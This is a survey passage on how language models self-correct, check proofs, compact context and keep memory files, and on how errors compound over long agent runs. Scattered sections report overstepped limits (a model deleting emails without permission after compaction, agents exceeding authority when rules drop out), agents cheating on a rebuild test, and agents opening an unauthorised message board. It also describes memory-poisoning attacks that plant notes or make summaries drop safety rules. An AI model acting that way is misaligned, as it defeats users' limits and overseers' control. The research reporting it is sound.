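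In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model that fails a task writes down what went wrong and reads this note before it tries again. In a text game set in a house, one agent failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp, noted where the lamp was, and went there first on its next attempt. Agents with such notes completed 130 of the 134 household tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the method raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%.

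A few months later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that such results depended on outside information. They gave models two chances to review and correct their answers, either with no help or with a program that stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right:

| Model and test | First answer | Two reviews, no help | Loop stopped when right |
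|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

In the formula above, even a useless critic leaves accuracy at p. These models did worse because they revised their answers instead of starting afresh, and a revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If revision fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones, one round changes accuracy by (1 − p)f − ph. For GPT-4 on school mathematics, p was 0.955, so f would have to be more than 21 times h for revision to help. If a program stops the loop whenever the answer is right, h is zero and accuracy cannot fall. But the program needs the right answer to do this, and a user who already has it has little need for the model's.

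The two sides had mostly tested different things. Reflexion's agents received feedback based on the correct answer after each attempt at a general-knowledge question, so they retried only when they were wrong. Most of Self-Refine's successes came on tasks where a fault is easier to see than to avoid. For example, a model can spot a missing required word more easily than a subtle error in its own algebra.

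Weak first prompts explain some of the remaining gains. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, the original prompt didn't make clear that the text had to use all of them, but the model had to identify missing ones when it gave feedback. In the original results for GPT-3.5, self-critique raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction into the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% in the first draft, and self-critique lowered it to 75.1%.

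A 2024 survey of this work, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, similarly found no earlier study in which models successfully corrected their own mistakes on general tasks using feedback from a model that had only been prompted to give it. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training.

### The same cost spent on more answers

Most early reports compared a loop of several drafts and critiques with a single answer, so part of the gain could have come from the extra computation. Huang and colleagues tested debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds, which took nine responses, scored 83.0% on school mathematics, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

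Mirzaei made this comparison more carefully, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 problems from each of two mathematics sets. The study counted every token generated, including critiques, and compared each method with majority voting that used the same number of tokens. Three of the methods had the model inspect its own output, and all three scored below voting for every model on both problem sets. Ten of the study's 36 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, and all ten favored voting over one of these three methods. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below voting on school problems and 6.3 points below it on competition problems.

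One part of the experiment isolates the model's judgement from everything else. The model wrote eight solutions, then either chose the best itself or left the choice to a count of the answers:

| Model size and problems | Model chooses | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, school | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5 billion, competition | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion, school | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3 billion, competition | 52.0% | 69.3% |
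| 7 billion, school | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion, competition | 71.3% | 72.7% |

At 7 billion parameters, the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. On these problems, choosing among finished answers becomes harmless as models grow, but rewriting them still does worse than voting at the largest size tested. These models are far smaller than today's leading models and were not trained specifically to criticise, so the result may not carry over.

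The measure of computation also favours self-critique, because it leaves out the tokens a critic has to read. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) estimates computation as two operations per parameter for each token read or written. When Mirzaei also counted reading, the disadvantage of letting the 1.5-billion-parameter model choose among its answers to school problems grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points.

Voting works only when the answers are short enough for a program to count and the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Iyengar notes that with enough attempts Llama-3-8B finds a correct answer to 98% of a set of competition problems, but voting never selects the correct answer for much more than 43% of them. Voting also can't be used on written proofs, because no two are the same. For such work, a system needs a critic that can judge each answer separately.

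### Training for self-correction

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can reverse the losses that Huang and colleagues found. Before training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of competition problems right. When the researchers asked it to look for a mistake and answer again, its score fell to 41.4%, because it corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

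Training the model to imitate successful corrections didn't solve this. It learned to give a good first answer and then repeat it almost unchanged, or to fix the older model's mistakes but not its own new ones. Kumar and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of answers. They first rewarded better second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's. Then they rewarded both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The trained model scored 60.0% on its first answer and 64.4% on its second. Its second answer corrected a wrong first answer on 5.8% of the problems and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 1.4%. Most of the improvement over the original model's revisions came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

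This method also beat voting alone with roughly the same compute. Voting over 32 independent solutions per problem added 7.4 points to the model's accuracy. When the model instead wrote 16 solutions and corrected each one once, voting over the corrected solutions added 10.5 points.

### Checking proofs

By 2025, some general reasoning models could check difficult work without special training as critics. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The model writes a proof and improves it once. Under a separate prompt, it then looks for faults without fixing them and sorts them into outright errors and gaps in justification. An optional step removes false alarms from the list. The model then revises the proof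 and checks it again. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems from 2025. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and picked the most promising, the scores were 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. The comparison didn't hold computation equal, because Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure as many times as they needed. Besides criticism, the loop also gave Gemini more room to finish, since it almost always used up its allowance of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft. An outside group tested the loop on a competition for university students, where Gemini scored 94.5% with it and 57.7% alone.

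Shared errors and lenient verdicts remained a problem for models that hadn't been trained as critics. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their model claimed its proofs were correct even when a separate critic easily found the flaws. They trained that critic on proofs that mathematicians had marked 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors, or 0 if fatally flawed. If the expert's mark was s and the critic's was s′, the critic received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|.

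A critic could still earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right mark and inventing the reason. So the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the critic's reward by this model's score. On a held-out set of proofs, the average quality of the criticism, as judged by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's marks stayed as accurate as before.

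Finally, they trained the proof writer to assess its own work. The quality of the proof made up 76% of its reward, and the accuracy of its self-assessment made up the other 24%. If the proof was hopeless, the writer could still earn up to 24% of the reward by describing the faults correctly, but it earned nothing if it claimed the proof was complete. The finished model could both write and check proofs.

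For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times before revising any. It then revised the best proofs in up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. These scores don't show how much of the success came from criticism and how much from the large number of attempts.

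Similar loops came into use in research in 2026. Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, passes each problem between a generator, a verifier and a reviser. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it repeats this until it reaches a reliable conclusion. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that it tackled four of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős on its own. It also solved six of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published.

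Those unpublished problems are the stronger evidence, because the model can't have read the answers. Erdős problems vary a lot in difficulty, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 as relatively easy. One of them had already appeared in a Chinese team selection test in 2012.

### Tests and proof checkers

Reflexion's programming agent wrote up to six tests for each problem, ran its program against them and read the results before revising. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the loop in turn:

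| What GPT-4 could use | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Written reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without written reflection | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

The model couldn't tell when to stop without tests, and it made harmful edits. When it had tests but no written criticism, it detected errors but didn't fix them well enough to improve its score. Written criticism helped here because the model used it to interpret a test result.

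The tests can be wrong, especially if the model writes them. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were incorrect. On MBPP, another set of short problems, the figure was 16.3%, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% for a single attempt.

Tests that people write also miss errors. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the standard tests for these two sets and ran many more tests on them. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Many weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because the errors that the standard tests missed limited their accuracy. When hidden bugs were counted as harmful, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

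A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, however. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong HumanEval programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. A passing program from GPT-4o is still more likely to be right, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. But a test suite that is adequate for one model may be too weak for a stronger one, so b has to be measured again whenever the model changes.

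Current systems often combine tests with trained self-criticism. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a loop for competitive programming in which a model trained to verify solutions judges each of its own programs several times. Rejected programs go back for revision along with a negative verdict. In preliminary experiments, adding unit tests to this loop improved the results further.

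A proof checker brings b to zero, or very close to it. In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a formal proof. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a mathematical physics project in which Gemini wrote an ordinary proof and Anthropic's Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The kernel gave a guarantee of correctness that neither model could give alone, because it rejects a wrong proof even if the models are unreliable or share the same blind spots.

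When b is zero, the formula gives 100% accuracy for any p above zero, but the loop needs 1/(pa) drafts on average. If one draft in a million is right, that is at least a million drafts. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement matches the problem they meant to solve.

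## Memory files and work that outlasts the context window

Repeated drafts and checks soon add up to more text than a model can read at once, as do long programming jobs. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that an average run of some current tests uses several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models' context windows hold. Even before the window is full, models tend to use text less well as it gets longer, which developers call context rot.

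The program that runs the model, often called a harness, then has to shorten the text or keep some of it elsewhere. The main methods differ in what they keep and who chooses it:

| Method | What stays available | What drops out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The latest messages | Older messages | A fixed rule |
| Compaction | A summary, often with the latest messages | Whatever the summary omits | The harness decides when, the model decides what |
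| Memory file | Whatever the model saves | Anything unsaved, and notes that no later run opens | The model, within the developer's instructions |
| Recursive call | The answer to a subproblem | The working behind it | The model, as it divides the task and answers each part |
| Shared files and messages | What agents pass on | Each agent's own working | Each agent, or a coordinator |

### Compaction

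Compaction replaces the history with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, does this. When the token count passes a threshold somewhat below the window's limit, the harness sends the model the whole history with a fixed instruction to summarise it. The model then continues from the summary. The next compaction summarises that summary and whatever has happened since, so a detail that one summary omits is usually missing from all later ones. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. Anthropic's Claude Code first tries simpler measures, such as shortening bulky command results. The method in *CompactionRL* (2026) keeps the most recent exchanges word for word alongside the summary.

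It would be slow and expensive for a harness to store the full history and summarise it again for every request. Tirmazi and colleagues work out the cost for Claude Fable 5 with a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000. Reading the history costs $8. Writing the summary costs $5 and takes about 26 minutes.

The model has to write the summary before it knows what it will need later. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this is the same problem as sending a single message to someone who must then answer a question the sender hasn't seen. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does.

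They used this result to test Anthropic's compaction service. They gave it 15,000 items and told it that it would later be asked only whether a particular item was among them. A Bloom filter suits this task well. It is a pattern of bits that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports one that isn't there. With about 10 bits per item, it wrongly reports about 1% of absent items. For 15,000 items, that takes 150,000 bits, or roughly 8,800 tokens at the maximum of 17 bits each. After compaction, the service's answers were close to random guesses and far worse than those of a Bloom filter of the same size. The test is harsh, since few tasks depend equally on 15,000 details, but it shows why an agent should save a long list to a file rather than rely on a summary.

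Developers now train models to write better summaries. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes that model as the company's first trained to work across several windows through compaction. Rewarding a model only for finishing the task is a weak way to teach summarizing. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the effect of one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries, so final success or failure is weak evidence of any one summary's quality. *RECAP* therefore adds a training signal for each compaction.

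### How far a small window can go

If a model can erase text it no longer needs, it can reason for much longer than its window would otherwise allow. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained small transformers to do this with three special markers. The first opens a subproblem, the second separates the working from the answer, and the third closes the subproblem. When the third marker appears, the program deletes the working and all three markers. If C is the earlier text, T the working and A the answer, the rule is:

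C (open) T (answer) A (close) → C A

For 983 × 43, the model could first treat 983 × 40 as a subproblem:

| Stage | Text in the window |
|---|---|
| Question | 983 × 43 |
| Working | 983 × 43 (open) 36,000 + 3,200 = 39,200; 39,200 + 120 = 39,320 |
| Answer | 983 × 43 (open) 36,000 + 3,200 = 39,200; 39,200 + 120 = 39,320 (answer) 983 × 40 = 39,320 (close) |
| After deletion | 983 × 43; 983 × 40 = 39,320 |

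It would then do the same for 983 × 3, get 2,949, and add the two results to reach 42,269.

Subproblems can contain further subproblems, and deleting the working for each one saves the most space when a model has to try many possibilities. A puzzle with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 combinations, but the window needs to hold only the current line of guesses and the results of those already finished. On one kind of logic puzzle with ten variables, deletion cut the most text the window had to hold from 151,661 tokens to 649. Yang and colleagues also tested Einstein's puzzle, in which clues about five houses reveal who owns the fish. With a window of 2,048 tokens, a model with 25 million parameters solved 97% of these puzzles when it could delete its working and 25% when it couldn't. The models had learned from a solver's worked examples, which marked what to delete, so the experiment doesn't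 show that a model would work out what to delete on its own.

In theory, such a model can run long computations in a small context window. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with this deletion rule can simulate any Turing machine. If the machine takes T steps and uses S tape cells, the transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to T and needs a window proportional to S. An ordinary chain of thought needs a window proportional to T.

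In the proof, the model waits until the text is more than twice as long as the machine's state before it rewrites the state and deletes the old text. Each rewrite is then no longer than the text it removes, so the rewrites increase the total number of tokens written by only a constant factor. If the model rewrote the whole state after every step, it would write about T × S tokens.

Space then becomes the limit. A deterministic machine that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, so a machine with 100 bits of memory can take at most 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, before it stops or loops. Few calculations need that many steps, but many need more than 100 bits. With a window that is polynomial in the length of the question, a model that deletes can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial space, while a model that keeps everything is limited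 to P, the class solvable in polynomial time. Most specialists believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

A model may not need special markers to work in a small window. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) let a 1.5-billion-parameter model reason for about 8,000 tokens, then cleared its window except for the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. In each later round the model wrote another 4,000 tokens, so five rounds gave it 24,000 tokens of reasoning. A fixed rule determined what was kept, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct answers. Training therefore encouraged the model to put whatever it would need later into the last 4,000 tokens.

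The trained model matched or beat the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens in one window. The method also needs less compute, because the compute used for attention grows with the square of a window's length but only in proportion to the number of rounds. For reasoning that averages 94,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take one Nvidia H100 chip 27 months with a single window and 7 months with resets. Even before this training, models kept most of their usual accuracy with resets. Such a blunt rule may hurt other kinds of work more, because a competition problem is short and a few lines can often sum up the progress on it.

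### Recursive calls

A model can also hand part of a task to a fresh copy of itself. The copy works in its own window and returns only its answer. This resembles PENCIL's subproblems, but the caller's text stays in storage outside the copy's window.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that, for a model whose context window is proportional to S, no way of managing a single text can beat good summarising, which solves the problems that fit in space S. With unlimited nested calls, the same model can solve any problem that takes time exponential in S. But the stack of waiting texts can grow exponentially deep, so this requires a vast amount of storage outside the window. Files on disk could serve the same purpose. Recursive calls also don't help a model find a fact in a long document unless it can fetch the right part.

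Yang, Srebro and Li tested recursion on Go positions on a 4-by-4 board. They trained the same small network in three formats and measured how often it reproduced a solver's whole search:

| Format | Searches like those in training | Longer searches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% |

All three versions predicted the right winner at least 96% of the time on positions like those in training. The formats differed much more in whether the network followed the search than in whether it got the winner right.

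Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, applied the idea to GPT-5 without further training. Their harness stores a long input as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The model writes code to search the text or split it into pieces. That code can call a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, on each piece and store the answers in other variables. Only a short extract of what the code prints enters the main model's 272,000-token window.

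The table below shows scores on three tasks. In the first, the model answers questions using 1,000 documents. In the second, it has to use almost every line of the input, and in the third, almost every pair of lines.

| Method | Documents (6 to 11 million tokens) | Every line (131,000 tokens) | Every pair (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
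| OpenCode, a programming agent, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Text in a variable, no calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the documents task, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the window where the model could search it, and OpenCode did this just as well without recursive calls. Recursive calls helped more on the other two tasks. Lost text probably had little to do with compaction's failure on the pairs task, since the whole input fits in GPT-5's window and GPT-5 scored the same without compaction. The comparison on documents is somewhat unfair to compaction, because a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries to save money.

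### Notes between sessions

Laboratories' own long-running agents rely heavily on files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a design inspired by how human engineers work. One agent first turns a request, such as a clone of the chat program Slack, into a list of features, which later sessions build one at a time. According to a summary by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, the first agent also sets up a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which records every version of the code. The feature list shows which features pass their tests.

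A new session can begin with an empty window, read the notes, start the program and choose the next unfinished feature. The Git history lets it undo a change that causes damage. The tests let it check whether a feature works instead of relying on an earlier session's claim. Anthropic later divided the work among three agents (a planner, a generator and an evaluator), which still used files to pass information between sessions.

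Some of these arrangements make up for the weaknesses of particular models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished jobs too early as it neared the end of its context window, so the company had the harness start again with a fresh window. Anthropic now cites this fix as an example of one based on an assumption that can become outdated as models improve.

Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version of the basic method in an evening with a short script and a task file. Most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes it secure, easier to monitor, and able to recover from failures. Researchers are also trying memories that people can't read. *REMORY* (2026), for example, pairs a text summary with a learned memory stored in a neural network.

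### How well agents resume their work

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction disrupts a task. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and stopped one successful run of each after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. One of 12 models then shortened the history to a tenth of its length, and the same agent continued from the shortened version. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12. Lost information may not explain every failure, because the agent could take only as many actions as the original run had left, so a correct but slower approach would also fail.

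The effect depended on where the agent's progress was stored:

| Point of interruption | Web search, with summary | Programming, with summary | Programming, files but no summary | Programming, original files and no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

The agent could finish a programming task 71.9% of the time from its edited files alone after an interruption three quarters of the way through. Adding the summary raised this by 14 percentage points, perhaps because it included the reasons for earlier decisions and the approaches that had failed. In web search, the evidence existed only in the history, so later interruptions risked losing more of it.

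This helps explain why Salle and colleagues found much less harm. They ran agents for hours on three demanding tests, including one in which the agent must rebuild a program from scratch. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made little difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on a test of reproducing research papers, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. No alternative clearly beat a plain summary, including saving the full history to disk and telling the model where to find it. The study covered only a few tasks from each test. In all of them, the goal stayed the same and the agent's work was on disk, so the agent could recover much of what a summary left out.

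When agents in *CompAct-Bench* failed, the summaries had often omitted or distorted information. Agents were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary left out a critical fact. Other summaries presented a guess as established fact, which happened in 57% of cases where the agent gave up or answered too early and 46% of cases where it ran out of actions.

Notes can also go out of date. If a progress file records that a feature works and a later change breaks it, the next session will rely on a false statement unless it runs the tests again.

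### Lost rules

A summary is most likely to omit rules about how to do the work. In the program-rebuilding test, the first message contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't wrap or adapt the original program. The instructions for writing summaries explicitly called for constraints that should persist, but Salle and colleagues found that the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. A typical summary by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules, while one by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. But the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

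The same pattern appears in real use. Salle and colleagues examined 44 programming sessions between people and agents and collected 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer what it is building from its files, but they rarely record that the user asked it not to touch something.

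In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not act until the user said so. It deleted nothing before compaction, but when the user then sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30% of sessions. In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the summary had left out the rule. When the user's next message repeated the rule, the model still deleted emails without permission in 13% of sessions.

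Shortening the text does not have to cause this harm. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models with a full history, with a summary that kept the user's limits, and with a summary that omitted them. They never exceeded their authority in the first two conditions, but did so substantially more often in the third. A harness can therefore avoid much of the risk by copying the rules word for word into every new window, which *Governance Decay* (2026) calls "constraint pinning". The harness still has to recognise which sentences are rules, and this is harder when a user adds them casually in the middle of a long session.

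### Ten thousand agents

Many agents, each with its own context window, can work on one problem at once if they can share results. The largest publicly described case is the run in which OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at the same time and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

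According to OpenAI's account, agents sent 2.7 million messages within their groups while working on this problem. Staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. In a smaller effort, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution in their prompts. People therefore chose some of what the agents read, including the result that started the final push.

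The 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, an average of 13 million each and about 48,000 for every message sent, so most of the text probably stayed with the agent that wrote it. Thirteen million tokens is many times what fits in the million-token context windows of other leading models, so the agents very likely had to summarise, save notes or start afresh. OpenAI doesn't say which they did, what the messages contained, whether the agents also shared files, or how they found and corrected one another's mistakes. GPT-6 Astra translated the final proof into Lean in a further 17 hours and the proof checker verified it, so the proof didn't depend on the accuracy of those messages.

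Agents can also create shared memory that nobody intended. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents in a set of security tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board that one of them had set up.

### Planted notes

Anything an agent reads can end up in its memory, including text written to mislead it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a document that says it is standard procedure to enter your password on an outside website. The agent saves this as company policy. In a later session, it reads the claim in its own notes, which may not show that the claim came from an untrusted document. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions could easily miss the document because it contains no command.

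Such attacks often work in some tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which one model saved planted text up to 99.8% of the time. When agents later retrieved such notes, they took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests. A whole attack can be much less likely to succeed, since the agent must save the note and then retrieve it at the right moment.

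An attacker can also plant text that makes compaction omit a safety rule from the summary, as *Governance Decay* describes. The agent's notes then contain no false statement or hostile instruction for a later check to find.

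## How errors build up over long runs

An agent's own mistakes, like false statements an attacker plants in its notes, become part of the text it reads next, and later steps may build on them. Since a longer run has more chances to go wrong, some researchers have argued that long reasoning is bound to fail.

### The compounding-error argument

Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability e, whatever came before, and one mistake is enough to ruin the result. The chance of success over n steps is then:

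(1 − e)^n

If each step has an error rate e, the chance of success falls to s after n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e) steps. When e is 0.001, it falls to 50% after about 693 steps and to 10% after about 2,300. If the model or its tools fix 90% of the mistakes, the effective error rate is 0.0001, and the chance of success falls to 50% after about 6,931 steps. That is ten times as many steps, but the chance of success still tends to zero as the run gets longer.

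The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this formula in 2023 to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed. His slide, quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". The argument also assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never recovers from an error. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, accepts the algebra and treats the premises as something to test by experiment.

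### How real runs differ

Mistakes in real runs are far from independent. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs. In two kinds of work they had a label for every step, so they could measure how often a step was wrong given the step before it:

| Previous step | Next step wrong, software engineering | Next step wrong, computer use |
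|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 40.4% | 58.1% |

This clustering makes a flawless run more likely than it would be if errors occurred independently at the same average rate. With the software figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong over a long run. At that rate, about 25% of 28-step runs would be flawless if errors were independent, compared with about 43% with clustering. Some of the clustering may reflect differences between tasks, since a wrong step probably comes from a hard task, where the next step is also more likely to be wrong.

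Agents also sometimes recover from their mistakes. They solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made one. In 38.5% of those runs, they never noticed the mistake. Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Software agents overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents, which worked in a terminal, usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Assuming that agents never recover is therefore fairly accurate for work without good tests, but not for programming with them.

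The error rate isn't constant either. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine mostly older or smaller models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. Of three candidate curves, the compounding formula, which assumes a constant error rate, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. So a success curve can look consistent with a constant error rate even when the rate is rising.

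A single error rate can also hide large differences between kinds of step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row with its reasoning mode off. The model had to number each record, add two figures and recognise any record it had seen before. It never lost count in 8,000 steps, but its error rate at recognising repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some of the later repeats were of records much further back. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, while its accuracy at addition hardly changed.

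### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to METR's time horizons. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and T, the half-life, is the agent's 50% horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

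t = T × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32T

If an agent has an 80% chance of finishing each of three equal stretches of work, it has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of finishing all three, so its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of finishing both.

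METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data, and judged by eye that the model's curve fitted about as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable number. But a later version of METR's study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts a factor of about three. The model fits human results even less well. People had a 50% success rate at an hour and a half, so the model predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

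In early 2026 the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^k)

The constant c sets the time scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. METR's ratios of four to six would correspond to a k of about 0.8 to 0.6. This evidence persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data don't show which is right.

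But a falling curve of this kind doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they go. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 160 minutes, and the hazard within every task is constant. Overall success is 58% on 20-minute tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, success would fall to 34% at 40 minutes, but it only falls to 45%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of METR's or Hamilton's type can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

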